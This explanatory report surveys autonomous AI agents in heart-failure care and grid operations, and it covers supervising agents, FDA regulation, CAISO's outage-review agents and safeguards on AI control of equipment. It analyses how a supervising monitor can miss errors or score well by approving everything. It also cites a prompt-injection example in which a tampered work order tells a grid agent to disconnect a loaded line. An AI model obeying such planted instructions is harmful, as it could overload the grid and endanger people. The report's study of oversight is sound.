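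In Atman's system, a language model would read the man's records and talk to him by telephone or chat, but a separate rules engine would decide his treatment. The engine contains more than 9,000 clinical criteria and 6,900 profiles for adjusting doses. It checks for reasons not to give a drug before proposing it, and records the logic and evidence behind each recommendation. It is deterministic, so the same facts always produce the same answer. Atman's co-founder Rahul Patel argues that a language model can't be left to act alone on reasoning that nobody can examine. He has a product to sell, but engineers can test a fixed engine far more thoroughly than a model whose answers vary.

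In UpDoc's design, clinicians write the rules, and the system compares every proposed action with approved protocols before carrying it out. If the AI proposed a higher dose of spironolactone when the man's last potassium result was too high, the rules would block it. The rules can only stop a proposal, so they would not help if the AI never suggested an increase that the man needed. *ARPA-H Awards UpDoc Up to $9.2M to Lead ADVOCATE Autonomous Clinical AI* (Pennic, 2026) names Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia as partners.

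Tempus is extending Olivia, its health app for patients. The system would continuously monitor health records and home heart-rate monitors, and run a deeper analysis when it detects a meaningful change. Tempus (2026), which reports an award of up to $9.5 million, describes an agent that delivers care "without direct human intervention". The announcements from Tempus and ARPA-H do not specify whether a language model or a set of rules would make the final decision about the spironolactone.

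Rules don't remove the risk from the language model, because the model supplies many of the facts they use. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (Shrestha, 2026) makes this point about an insulin product that UpDoc already sells. A wrong unit, a misunderstood meal or a missed symptom can make a sound calculation give the wrong result. The man on spironolactone might mention that he has switched to a salt substitute, and many of these contain potassium. If the model records only that he is eating less salt, the rules may allow a dose increase they would otherwise block.

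Strict rules also limit how much work an agent can take over. According to FDA (2025) documents, UpDoc's insulin software locks and tells patients to seek medical attention if they report a symptom their protocol doesn't cover. Heart-failure patients often have several other illnesses, so an equally strict agent could send many cases back to the clinics it is meant to relieve.

### Stanford's supervising agent

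Warraich expects the supervising agent to be harder to build than the clinical one. The solicitation requires the supervisor to monitor both what the patient tells the clinical agent and what that agent does. It estimates the risk of acting and of not acting, then lets the action go ahead or sends it to a clinician. If the clinical agent's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisor has to stop it and switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to work with agents that treat other diseases.

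Stanford University is building the supervisor in three stages, each using more computing power than the last. ARPA-H describes the design in one sentence, so the details of each stage are partly inferred from the stage's name.

1. The outlier filter looks for inputs and actions that differ from the usual pattern. A proposal to triple the man's dose would stand out. A filter like this is cheap enough to run on everything.
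2. The rule screen compares the case with explicit limits, such as a potassium level above which no patient should get more spironolactone.
3. The auditing agent investigates the case. It could search the man's record and the medical literature, then test each claim behind the recommendation separately, for example that his kidney function is stable. It gives a reason for each verdict, which a clinician can inspect.

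The design saves money only if most cases never reach the auditor. But if an action has to look suspicious at each stage to reach the next, the system misses any error that one of the three stages misses. For example, if the filter detects 90% of errors, and the screen and the auditor each detect 95% of the errors that reach them, the system would catch about 81%. Fewer errors would escape if either early stage could send a case straight to the auditor, but the auditor would have more work.

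ARPA-H also wants the supervisor to respond in under a second by the end of the second year, but an audit that searches the literature will probably take longer. A dose change can wait a few minutes for the audit, but if the man reports chest pain, the clinical agent has to answer at once, and the auditor could only review the answer afterwards.

### Errors both agents could miss

A supervisor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it supervises. The solicitation therefore requires developers to keep the two technically independent and train them separately, partly to reduce "AI sycophancy", a model's tendency to agree too readily.

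The two agents may make the same errors even though they are trained separately. ARPA-H won't pay either team to create a foundation model, the large general-purpose model that underlies a specialised system, so both will adapt existing models and could choose the same one. Both will also use records from the same health systems. If the clinical agent never recorded the potassium in the man's diet, an auditor won't find it in his record. The auditor could catch the mistake by reading the original conversation, which the solicitation allows, but only if the man mentioned the salt substitute.

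ARPA-H's targets allow an estimate of how much this matters. By the end of the second year, the clinical agent's serious error rate should be below 3%, and the supervisor should assess the agent's accuracy correctly more than 95% of the time. If the agent took 1,000 actions, 30 of them seriously wrong, and the supervisor correctly judged 95% of both good and bad actions, the supervisor would miss one or two of the errors. But if ten of the 30 came from a blind spot the two agents shared, it would miss about 11. In either case it would also stop about 48 sound actions, so clinicians would see more false alarms than real errors, which makes automation bias more likely.

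A supervisor could also meet the 95% target without catching any errors, because approving all 1,000 actions would make it right 97% of the time. ARPA-H's list of targets does not separate missed errors from false alarms or define a serious error. The evaluators will need to do both before the percentages mean much.

### Independent tests, shadow mode and trials

ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to test the agents. The laboratory isn't building any of them, so it is more independent than the Doctronic doctors who reviewed their own company's AI in Utah. The solicitation sets this schedule.

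| Month | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 9 | First independent test, with simulated patients |
| 12 | ARPA-H may drop weaker teams |
| 21 | Second independent test, with human users, against cardiologists |
| 24 | Deadline for FDA submission; ARPA-H chooses the agents for the trials |
| 24–39 | Randomised trials in health systems |

In the independent tests, the clinical agents must show that they are not meaningfully worse than cardiologists at diagnosis, treatment, reasoning and empathy. Testers will also try unusual cases to find the agents' limits. Testing on simulated patients is safe, but it covers only the problems that somebody thought to include.

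In shadow mode, an agent makes decisions about real cases, but they don't take effect. The agent might recommend more spironolactone for the man while his doctor makes the actual decision, and researchers then compare the two. Atman plans a shadow-mode study at one centre before its FDA submission, and the health care organisation Kaiser Permanente plans to use the method before its trial. Shadow mode can show whether an agent copes with incomplete records, but not what would have happened to the man on the higher dose. Agreement with doctors is also an imperfect measure, because current practice leaves most patients below their target doses and a good agent should often disagree with it.

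Only a trial can show whether patients do better. Kaiser Permanente will receive up to $16 million over three years and plans to enrol about 2,500 patients at up to 21 medical centres in Northern California. Half will get care supported by the agent, and the rest will get routine care. A consortium led by the Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI) will test agents and their supervisors in five health systems with large rural populations. Its technical lead, the cardiologist Manesh Patel, says that AI is reshaping medicine "with great promise but little proof". The solicitation requires the trials to track hospital admissions, emergency visits, deaths from heart disease and serious adverse events.

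Kaiser Permanente describes an agent that assists patients and their physicians, under appropriate oversight from cardiologists. A trial with this oversight could show that AI improves doctors' decisions, but it would provide less evidence that the agent is safe on its own, which ARPA-H hopes to establish. The trial's 2,500 patients are also too few to rule out rare harms. If none of the 1,250 people in the agent's group suffered a particular injury, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 400.

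The companies must apply to the FDA by month 24, when the randomised trials are about to begin. Unless the FDA waits for the trial results, the applications will have to rely on the independent tests and smaller studies.

A small trial has already tested a similar idea in 60 patients with newly diagnosed heart failure and a weakened heartbeat (Navarese, 2026, *Design and architecture of a generative AI supported nonphysician delivered model*). Researchers randomly assigned them to standard care from doctors or nurses, or to care guided by an AI assistant and delivered every two weeks by nonmedical staff, with minimal remote supervision by doctors. After 12 weeks, the AI group had better treatment with every class of drug, fewer hospital admissions and lower levels of a blood marker of strain on the heart. The researchers found no safety disagreements between the AI's recommendations and the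 clinicians'.

The result is encouraging, since undertreatment is the problem ADVOCATE is meant to solve. But if patients in standard care had fewer appointments, frequent contact may account for part of the benefit. With so few patients, a handful of admissions could also change the comparison. And the staff delivering the care could notice when a patient looked unwell, whereas ADVOCATE's agents would deal with patients directly.

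### How the FDA treats software that acts

The FDA authorises a medical device for a stated use. Warraich told Fierce Healthcare that the agency "cannot authorize an AI doctor" but can authorise a technology that improves outcomes in heart failure. He chose a high-risk disease partly because the FDA would clearly have authority over the product, whereas its authority over low-risk health software is often unclear.

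The FDA cleared UpDoc's insulin product for adults with type 2 diabetes in December 2025, an example of how a narrow use can make authorisation easier. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case an insulin-dose calculator called d-Nav. With UpDoc's product, a doctor chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, and how the dose is adjusted. The patient can report blood glucose by voice or chat, and the software calculates the next dose from the doctor's settings. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* cites tests of the software and its usability, but no clinical studies.

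Shrestha, whose firm helps companies obtain FDA clearance, thinks the product qualified for this route because its use was narrow and its risks were well controlled. In June 2026 UpDoc announced it as the first FDA-cleared clinical AI platform of its kind. ADVOCATE aims to produce the first authorised clinical agent, but its agent would be the first only if UpDoc's conversational dose calculator doesn't count as one.

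An agent that manages four classes of heart drug has a much broader task than d-Nav. Atman plans to use the FDA's De Novo route, which is for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. At month 12 it intends to apply for an Investigational Device Exemption, which allows a company to study an unauthorised device in patients. ARPA-H wants the FDA to recognise Stanford's supervisor AI as a Medical Device Development Tool, a category for methods that companies can use to evaluate their devices.

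All these routes depend on the FDA knowing what it is assessing. A manufacturer must resubmit a device if a change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Language models change often, because suppliers replace them and developers rewrite their instructions. ADVOCATE's agents are also meant to keep learning from clinicians' feedback. Any of these changes could alter how an agent interprets a remark about a salt substitute, even if nobody meant to change the treatment. Resubmitting the device for every update would be slow, but otherwise patients might use a version the FDA had never assessed.

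The FDA's partial solution is a predetermined change control plan. The company describes future changes and their tests in advance, and can then make the changes without a new submission. UpDoc's plan covers changes such as new insulin products, more languages and new ways to enter data. Every update must pass all its tests and keep the dosing logic deterministic. Data from a new source must match manually entered data exactly. A glucose reading can meet that standard, but there is no single correct way to record a conversation about symptoms as data. Shrestha adds that the FDA's public documents don't identify the language model, its version or its settings, so outsiders can't tell how UpDoc controls changes to it.

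Atman and UpDoc make the problem smaller by keeping the conversation separate from the treatment decision. A company can then leave the rules alone when it updates the language model, and replay a fixed set of recorded conversations to check that the new model extracts the same facts. No set of recordings will include everything a patient might say, so ARPA-H is counting on the supervisor to find the remaining errors after authorisation. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has endorsed the programme as a way to help work out how to monitor autonomous clinical AI continuously. But in its solicitation ARPA-H expects the supervisor to keep learning too, so the FDA will also have to decide when a changed supervisor needs a new assessment.

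## Energy: agents that review power outages for California's grid operator

The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which runs most of the state's electricity grid, uses AI agents to help decide when power plants and transmission lines can shut down for maintenance. The agents are part of Genie, a system from the software company Open Access Technology International (OATI). They analyse requests and advise staff, who make the decisions. CAISO relies on these staff to catch the agents' mistakes, whereas in the ADVOCATE programme a second AI is meant to do this. The main risk is that both the agents and the people reading their reports miss a shutdown that would endanger the grid.

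### Why a grid operator reviews outages

A grid operator keeps the supply of electricity equal to demand at every moment. It tells power plants how much to produce and makes sure no line carries more than it safely can. CAISO does this for 80% of California and parts of Nevada, according to the American Public Power Association. Under the name RC West, it is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, so it makes the final decision on outages that affect the wider grid.

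In this industry, an outage is any period when equipment is out of service, even if nobody loses power. Suppose three lines feed a city, and any one can carry the whole load on a mild day. Taking one out for repairs is safe, because the city would still have power if a second line failed. But if the owners of two lines schedule repairs for the same week, a single fault on the third would black out the city. The operator therefore has to check each request against the other outages, the expected demand and the possible failure of other equipment.

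Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* gives figures on RC West's workload from a panel at a 2026 engineering conference. RC West receives more than 500 new requests for generation outages and 200 for transmission outages every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time. Analysts spend a total of about 40 hours per outage day reviewing them. If they spent those hours only on the new requests, each request would get about three and a half minutes.

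In *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, CAISO's technology chief, Abdul-Rahman, and a senior adviser, Gopinathan, compare the work to airport security, where staff must check every entry because a single error can have serious consequences. A request that gives the wrong dates or leaves out equipment can cause trouble hours before anyone notices the mistake. They describe much of the checking as repetitive, and the volume peaks in spring and autumn, when owners do most of their maintenance.

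### What the agents do

Khuhro, who is a senior vice president at OATI, describes four kinds of agent in the version CAISO now uses.

| Agent | What starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow agent | A nightly schedule | Analyses the outages and writes a report that flags anomalies |
| Advisor agent | A reviewer's question | Answers from operating procedures and past data, with citations |
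| Recon agent | Runs continuously | Monitors critical outages and sends alerts as conditions change |
| Autonomous agents | An event or the orchestrator | Combine analysis, monitoring and advice |

The agents share information through a common orchestrator. Reviewers use the agents through a chatbot, the nightly reports and a map of each area's spare generating capacity.

The components were narrower during the pilot in July 2025. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes one agent that used CAISO's own dictionary to scan requests and their free-text notes for important terms, and flagged discrepancies. Another searched for similar past outages. The dictionary matters because grid staff use many abbreviations. Khuhro gives the example of "Which outages impact COI?", which a general chatbot might take to be about a certificate of insurance rather than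 the California-Oregon Intertie, a major transmission link.

The advisor agent uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches the documents for relevant passages and then gives them to the language model to answer from. This makes invented answers less likely and lets the reviewer check the source, but it doesn't help if the search misses the right passage.

### One request from submission to decision

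CAISO's *Generation Outages* (2026), the operating procedure in force since February, sets out who makes each decision about an outage. The steps below combine that procedure with Khuhro's and Latitude Media's descriptions of the agents. In this example, the owner of a 200-megawatt gas unit wants to shut it down for four days in April to repair a turbine.

1. The owner's representative enters the request in CAISO's outage management system, with the dates, the type of work, a short description and the time the unit would need to return in an emergency. A request made seven days or less before the start counts as a forced outage, which falls under different rules.
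2. The outage management system applies fixed rules. Because the shutdown removes at least 50 megawatts, a dispatcher must give final approval on the day. Staff can add this requirement to a smaller outage, but they can't remove it from this one.
3. CAISO's planners study the effect on reliability and confirm or deny the request. The reliability coordinator also has to assess it. A planner can ask the advisor agent which procedures apply and what happened during similar outages.
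4. The night before the shutdown, the workflow agent analyses the request along with the others for the next day. If the owner's notes mention a transformer that does not appear in the form, the agent should flag the mismatch.
5. Reviewers read the report, with the evidence for each recommendation, and follow up on whatever looks wrong.
6. On the day, a dispatcher decides whether the shutdown can begin. The recon agent watches for changes, such as the failure of another plant nearby. The reliability coordinator can still order the owner to cancel.

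Genie's level of autonomy depends on the action. Nobody directs the nightly analysis or the monitoring, so both are close to level 5 on the five-level scale. The decision about the gas unit is at level 1, since people make it and the AI only supplies information. Genie therefore has considerable autonomy but little agency, and by Inria's test much of it would hardly count as agentic.

### What CAISO has gained

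Khuhro reports that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, or about one second per request. It checks modelling and market effects, compares requests with past outages and searches for keywords. Finding a procedure or a wiring diagram used to take minutes and now takes seconds. The map of spare capacity gives operators information they did not have before.

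These results come from the company that sells the system, although a CAISO adviser presented them at the panel. CAISO's own statement dates from the pilot and reports no results. The eight minutes is the computer's time only. People still have to read the reports and make the decisions, so it is unclear how many of the 40 analyst hours CAISO has saved. OATI's Abhimanyu Thakur told Latitude Media in 2025 that the first measure of success would be the total time operators spent on reviews, and that CAISO was still working out a baseline. Khuhro now gives something like that baseline, but doesn't say how long reviewers need with Genie.

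Neither Khuhro's account nor CAISO's statement gives an error rate, so outsiders can't tell how many dangerous outages the agents miss or how many harmless ones they flag. Government Technology reported that CAISO would set the criteria for judging the pilot, and Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan mentioned "performance targets" without listing them. CAISO has since put Genie into daily use, so it was presumably satisfied with the results.

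### Would reviewers find an outage the agents missed?

An audience member at the 2026 panel asked how to test for critical events that a model misses. The panel recommended comparing the AI with established methods, testing each use and each area separately, and keeping people involved as a second safeguard.

The strength of that defence depends on how reviewers save time. If they save it by finding the right diagram faster, they can examine every request as carefully as before. But if they save it by reading only the flagged requests, a dangerous outage without a flag gets less attention than it did before Genie. Automation bias could have the same effect even if CAISO tells its staff to read everything. In Thakur's own example, an operator no longer searches hundreds of documents because the AI has picked out the three most important, so the operator has little reason to open a fourth that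 might contain the warning.

CAISO's planners study outages whether or not an agent flags them, and grid software can calculate whether losing another line would cause an overload. If the gas unit's shutdown would overload a line, this calculation should show it even when the nightly report does not. The calculation is less useful when the outage request is wrong. If the owner forgot to list a transformer, the software would simulate a grid with the transformer still working and find no problem. A careful reader might notice the transformer in the notes. CAISO wants Genie to help with this kind of reading, and agents' mistakes matter most here because the software is least able to catch them.

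Unusual cases are also a problem for an agent that compares each request with past ones. A shutdown may look identical to ten earlier ones that went well, but this time a nearby line is also out. With 3,000 active outages there are about 4.5 million possible pairs. In most pairs the outages are too far apart to affect each other, but no team could read through the rest every day. Reviewers working without AI would miss some dangerous combinations too, so a fair test would compare the agent with their previous record, which CAISO has not published either.

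### What a test for missed cases would need

An overall accuracy figure can hide missed cases, as with ARPA-H's target for the supervising agent. *Artificial Intelligence* (Dziho, 2026), a presentation for the regional body that oversees grid reliability in Texas, describes a simple model trained to predict which points on a test network were at risk of abnormal voltage. The model classified 84% of 45 points correctly and raised only 2 false alarms, but it missed 5 of the 21 points that were at risk, or almost a quarter. It was a teaching example unrelated to Genie.

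To measure misses, CAISO would need a set of outages it already knows to be dangerous. It could get one in several ways, each with a weakness.

| Source of test cases | How it would work | What it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Past requests | Replay requests that staff denied or corrected, without showing the agents the outcome | Dangers that staff also missed |
| Planted errors | Change a date or delete a transformer in copies of real requests | Errors nobody thought to plant |
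| Grid simulation | Calculate the effects of every outage and likely combination, then compare the results with the flags | Errors in the data the simulation uses |
| Blind audit | Have staff review a random sample of unflagged requests without seeing the report | Rare dangers outside the sample |

According to Latitude Media, OATI used synthetic test cases during development and had CAISO's operators test each agent separately. Separate tests make it easier to find a faulty agent, but they can't show whether a mistake by the keyword agent reaches the final report or whether the reviewer notices it.

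The test also needs enough dangerous cases. If Genie flagged all 60 dangerous outage requests in a test, CAISO could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such requests. To lower that limit to 1%, Genie would have to flag about 300 without a miss. Dangerous requests are presumably uncommon, so most of the 300 would have to be artificial or come from several years of records.

A blind audit would take fairly little time. Reviewing 5% of 500 requests a day would mean checking 25, which would take about an hour and a half at the present average of three and a half minutes each. If one in every 1,000 unflagged requests had a serious problem, and the auditors noticed every such problem in their sample, they would find about nine a year. That would be enough to show that serious problems go unflagged, but too few to measure precisely how often.

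None of this would show how the nightly report affects the staff who review the requests. To find out, CAISO could give two groups of staff the same requests, with the same planted errors, and let only one group use the report. If that group found more of the errors Genie had flagged but fewer of those it had missed, the report would be drawing attention away from the missed errors. CAISO could then decide whether the additional errors caught justified the additional errors missed, or require staff to read certain requests in full regardless of the flags.

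### Agents that call physics-based solvers

A language model can't reliably calculate how electricity will flow through a network. Researchers have therefore built agents that leave the calculation to a solver, a conventional program that works out flows and voltages from the laws of physics. One of these is GridMind, a prototype from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. (OATI sells an unrelated product with the same name.)

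*GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025) describes two main tasks. Optimal power flow sets each power plant's output to meet demand at the lowest total cost without breaking any physical limit. In contingency analysis, a solver removes one line at a time and calculates whether the remaining equipment could handle the load. An engineer types a request in ordinary language, and the model plans the steps and calls the solver. The software then checks the result, for example whether supply and demand balance to within a tiny margin, before the model explains it. Each number in the explanation must come from stored solver output.

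The researchers tested six language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. All six succeeded every time at optimal power flow, for which a solver gives a reference answer. For contingency analysis, the agents had to name the five most critical lines and the worst overload. Five models named the same five lines and reported a worst overload of 137%. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, named one different line and reported 165%.

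Jin and colleagues suggest that GPT-5 Mini may have used a different approach or found stress that the others missed. They had no reference answer, so they could not say which list was right. Agreement among five models is some evidence for the first list, but if the 165% overload is real, all five missed the worst danger on the grid. The test grid has fewer than 200 lines and transformers, so a short conventional program could simulate the loss of each one and sort the overloads. That would show which overload is worst, though ranking the lines also involves judgement about voltage and lost supply.

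The result weakens Kim's claim, in Argonne National Laboratory's feature article about the project, *GridMind*, that all numerical results and recommendations come from trusted, tested tools. According to the paper, the language model produces the ranking by weighing the solver's results. Even if the solver calculates every number correctly, the model can request the wrong study or put the results in the wrong order. For someone reviewing outages, leaving a dangerous line off the list is as serious as getting a number wrong.

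*Grid-Mind* (2026) describes a separate system with a similar name, an agent that studies whether a new power plant or large customer can safely connect to the grid. It divides the work in a comparable way, with the model planning the study and interpreting the results while solvers make the quantitative decisions. In the latest run of its tests, it passed 49 of 56 scenarios, or 87.5%. That pass rate could be useful for a first draft that an engineer checks, but it is too low for unchecked decisions.

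Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working on the data that such agents need. PNNL researcher Alex Anderson said at the same panel that language models invent categories of grid data and sometimes write queries in the wrong language. PNNL's design gives the agents a standard vocabulary for describing equipment and lets them call solvers through the Model Context Protocol. The agent looks for overloads and voltage problems, checks the available remedies and then reruns the contingency analysis with its proposed remedy in place, which can show that the remedy fails. The analysis still depends on current data, and Anderson warned that stale data could lead to cascading failures. Khuhro's summary of the presentation includes no test results.

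Other projects are at a similar stage. NREL, the US renewable energy laboratory, calls its report on eGridGPT the first research to apply language models to decisions in grid control rooms. The laboratory, now named NLR, plans next to connect eGridGPT to an automated digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid (*NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations*, 2025). The industry research institute EPRI (2026) has built aLLarMa, which answers questions about live alarms.

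Genie appears to rely less on simulation than GridMind does. Khuhro mentions "modeling" checks in the nightly run, but this could mean a simulation of the grid or a check that the request describes the equipment correctly. He also writes that agents can rerun contingency analysis to validate their recommendations, but doesn't say whether Genie does so every night. If it does, reviewers could use the solver's results to check some of the missed cases, but they would still need another way to find errors in the requests.

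### NERC's position

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids. Its early statements on AI were mostly optimistic. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, a response to the US Department of Energy after the White House's October 2023 executive order on AI, concentrated on how AI could support reliability.

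More recently, NERC has mainly treated AI as a consumer of electricity. Its *2025 ERO Reliability Risk Priorities Report* (2025) has five categories of risk, including security and extreme events, but AI in control rooms is not one of them. Utility Dive lists six themes from the report, beginning with large new loads. NERC has since drafted standards for data centres and other computing facilities that use at least 50 megawatts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). It sent the proposal to the federal energy regulator in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). These rules concern the power that AI uses and would not apply to Genie's advice.

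NERC's Texas regional body has been more specific about AI as a tool. Dziho's presentation lists AI as a moderate risk and describes it as "not a replacement for engineers or operators". It advises that people review AI recommendations and that utilities fit AI into NERC's existing standards. CAISO's arrangement is consistent with this advice, but the presentation is educational and not binding.

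NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of systems that monitor or control the grid. According to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, and they neither permit nor forbid it. OATI hosts Genie's models in its own data centres, which it says follow the CIP standards voluntarily. That may protect CAISO's data from intruders, but it is little evidence that the agents would notice a dangerous outage.

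Updates to the AI are another gap, as they are for the heart-failure agents. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a supplier's model update can alter the recommendations an operator sees without changing the configuration record that the standards require. The update might then never trigger the utility's procedure for approving changes. OATI, which controls Genie's models, could announce each update in advance so that CAISO can repeat any test for missed cases before its reviewers rely on the new version.

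## Energy: whether AI may control physical equipment

CAISO's agents only advise the staff who review outages, but other AI systems already adjust pumps, valves and chillers without waiting for approval. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as power plants and substations. A wrong command to this equipment can burn out a transformer or injure a worker.

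On 3 December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI in systems that control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with partners including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The guidance strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions, but it does not rule out AI control of equipment.

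### The layers of operational technology

The agencies use the Purdue model, a common scheme that sorts an industrial site's devices and networks into levels, from equipment that interacts with the physical process at the bottom to business systems at the top.

| Level | What it contains | AI the agencies place there |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and devices that move or switch equipment | None directly; the devices supply data for training predictive models |
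| 1: Local controllers | Small computers that regulate one process or production line | Lightweight predictive models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a safe state |
| 2: Local supervision | Control-room systems and operators' screens for one process | Predictive models that warn of early equipment trouble |
| 3: Site-wide supervision | Systems that record and manage operations across the site | Models that predict maintenance needs and advise operators |
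| 4 and 5: Business networks | Office and company-wide computer systems | AI agents and language models that improve workflows and analyse data |

The table describes typical and potential uses, not permissions. Still, the separation is useful in practice because a language model on the business network can analyse data from a power plant without being able to send commands back. A mistake in its report can therefore move a valve only if a person acts on it.

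### What the agencies advise

The guidance has four principles for the companies that own or run the equipment.

1. Understand AI. Staff should know how AI can fail, and they should keep the skills to run the equipment without it.
2. Consider whether AI suits the job. Owners should first ask whether established technology would do. They should also require suppliers to disclose any AI in their products and let the operator switch it off.
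3. Establish governance and assurance. Everyone involved needs a defined responsibility, and engineers should test a new system on separate equipment before connecting it to a working plant.
4. Build in oversight and failsafes. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs, set limits for safe behaviour and keep a way back to conventional automation or manual control.

CISA and ASD's ACSC conclude that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false data.

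"Safety" here means only preventing physical harm to people and property. Deciding whether to shut down a boiler with rising pressure is a matter of safety, but choosing which of two properly working boilers to run tonight to save gas usually isn't.

The general advice on control is less strict. The agencies want operators to "limit" AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to be careful because problems can grow before anyone notices them. This does not rule out unattended control, but the guidance does not specify how much is acceptable.

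### Reasons for caution

Developers usually build some randomness into a language model, so the same readings can lead to different answers. This makes testing harder, because a model that handles an alarm correctly in one test may mishandle the same alarm later. Other kinds of AI model can become less accurate as conditions move away from those in the training data, a problem known as drift. For example, a model that learned a transformer's normal temperatures before a solar farm opened nearby may misjudge them afterwards.

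Engineers may also be unable to work out why a model made a decision, which slows repairs and complicates audits. The agencies consider it an open question whether current tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for OT. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why.

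AI can give attackers new ways into a plant's systems, especially if it needs a permanent internet connection. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no lasting access to the plant's network. Agents that read documents are also vulnerable to prompt injection. Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, gives the example of a tampered work order containing an instruction to disconnect a heavily loaded line to clear a diagnostic code. The agent's command would be correctly formatted but could overload the rest of the grid.

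Operators who rely on AI may lose the skill to run equipment by hand, which they would need most when the AI failed. Conventional automation carries this risk too, and attackers can break into ordinary controllers as well as AI agents. Unpredictability is a stronger objection to language-model agents. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can create new sequences of actions, which traditional automation can't.

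### Events too fast for people

Some of the actions that keep a power grid running happen too quickly for a person to approve. When lightning causes a short circuit, a protective relay detects the surge in current and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect the line, often within about a tenth of a second. If a large power plant fails, the grid's frequency starts to fall within seconds and automatic controls raise the output of other plants. If the frequency keeps falling, relays cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. The time available to respond is shrinking as solar panels, wind turbines and batteries replace heavy spinning generators, whose momentum slows changes in frequency.

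These devices mostly follow fixed rules, so their long record supports automatic control but is little evidence for control by a language model. A model that takes several seconds to write a plan is also too slow for most events that people can't respond to in time. Language-model agents are better suited to problems that develop over minutes or hours, such as an overloaded line or restoring power after a storm. In many of those cases a person has time to approve the action, so the need for speed is a weaker reason to let the agent act without approval.

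### AI that already runs equipment

Google's data-centre cooling is the best-known example of closed-loop AI control, in which a system measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to apply. Operators found this took too much effort, so the companies let the AI apply the settings itself, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

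Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system chose the most efficient settings that met its safety limits. It had eight safeguards:

- It discarded actions when it had low confidence in them.
- It checked each action against the operators' limits, and a controller at the data centre checked it again.
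- It monitored the cooling continuously for violations.
- It switched to a neutral state if one occurred.
- It made that switch gradually, to avoid sudden changes.
- The cloud software and the data centre stayed in constant communication.
- Conventional rules could take over from the AI.
- Operators could override it at any time.

Google also restricted the AI to a narrow range of settings, which gave up some savings for safety.

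Gamble and Gao report that cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level at launch and about 30% better after nine months. They measured the energy needed per unit of cooling, so the data centres' total electricity use fell by much less. The figures are Google's own. According to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), critics faulted a 40% saving that Google reported in 2016 because nobody had peer-reviewed or reproduced it. A better-documented experiment at Google cut costs by 17.9%, and a 2025 study of another method in a working data centre found energy savings of 14–21%. These results make savings of around a fifth more credible than 40%.

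The automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced in October 2025 that several AI agents were controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili plant in Saudi Arabia. This process typically uses liquid amine to wash carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide out of natural gas. Steam then heats the amine so the plant can reuse it.

Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before connecting them to the real controls. It introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. In initial results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. However, Yokogawa sells the system, and the detailed evaluation was still under way. In its announcement, Yokogawa does not explain how it calculated the savings or how often the safety functions activated.

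Neither company describes using a language model to control the equipment. Yokogawa's agents use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which actions work best. Both systems adjust settings within one well-understood process, and Google's can correct a poor choice five minutes later. An agent that can disconnect power lines has less room for error. Even in cooling, *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from real use has not kept up with the algorithms.

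### Propose, check and enforce

Engineers can make it safer for a language model to act on a grid by dividing the work among three systems. The language model proposes an action. A physics model calculates the effects and blocks the action if it would break a limit. A conventional controller then enforces hard limits on the equipment, whatever the other two have done.

Suppose three identical lines form a triangle between a western power plant, an eastern power plant and a city. Each line can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The city uses 180 MW, of which the western plant supplies 150 and the eastern plant 30. Nobody can choose which line the electricity takes, because it divides among all the available paths. Here, two-thirds of each plant's output flows straight to the city, and one-third takes the longer route past the other plant. The line from the western plant to the city therefore carries:

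2/3 × 150 + 1/3 × 30 = 110 MW

Power-transfer distribution factors are fractions that give the change in a line's flow when one unit of power enters the grid at one point and leaves at another. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find promising actions quickly, then tests those actions in a more exact simulation.

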